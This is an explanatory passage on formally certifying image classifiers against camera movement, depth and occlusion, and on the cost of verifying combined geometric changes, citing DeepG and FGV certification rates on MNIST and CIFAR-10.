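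### Depth, hidden surfaces and combined changes

In a scene with depth, moving the camera sideways may reveal part of a wall that a nearby post had hidden. The homography cannot reproduce that part because the original photograph does not contain it.

Hanjiang Hu and colleagues use smoothing to certify classifiers against camera movement in scenes with depth. Durand and colleagues note that this requires a point cloud, a set of measured positions in three dimensions. A program can project those points into the moved camera's view, so that near and distant objects shift by the right amounts. Someone has to scan the scene beforehand, which is practical for a fixed warehouse but not for a car approaching an unfamiliar road sign.

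Hidden surfaces are also a problem for methods that rely on slope limits. When the edge of the post crosses a pixel, the pixel's value can jump from the colour of the post to the colour of the wall. The slope has no finite limit at a jump, so sampling a few camera positions and shifting a line no longer gives a sound bound. A real sensor averages light over each pixel, which turns the jump into a steep ramp, but the slope limit is then so high that the program needs very narrow pieces.

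Each added parameter multiplies the number of pieces to verify. Covering a 60-degree range in one-degree pieces takes 60 runs of the verifier. Two such parameters take 3,600 runs, and all six camera movements at that resolution would take about 47 billion. Proofs for combinations exist mainly for small changes. For MNIST digits with up to 5% scaling, 5 degrees of rotation and slight changes in contrast and brightness, DeepG certified 34% of digits on a network trained without CGT, and FGV certified 92.6% on a network trained with it. On CIFAR-10, with only 1% scaling, one degree of rotation and similarly slight changes in contrast and brightness, FGV certified 42.3%.

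Several objects can also move independently within one picture, as cars do on a road. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) studies this case for networks that steer a machine from camera images. Each moving object adds its own parameters, and bounds often become too loose to prove anything when they are propagated through operations that turn one image into another.
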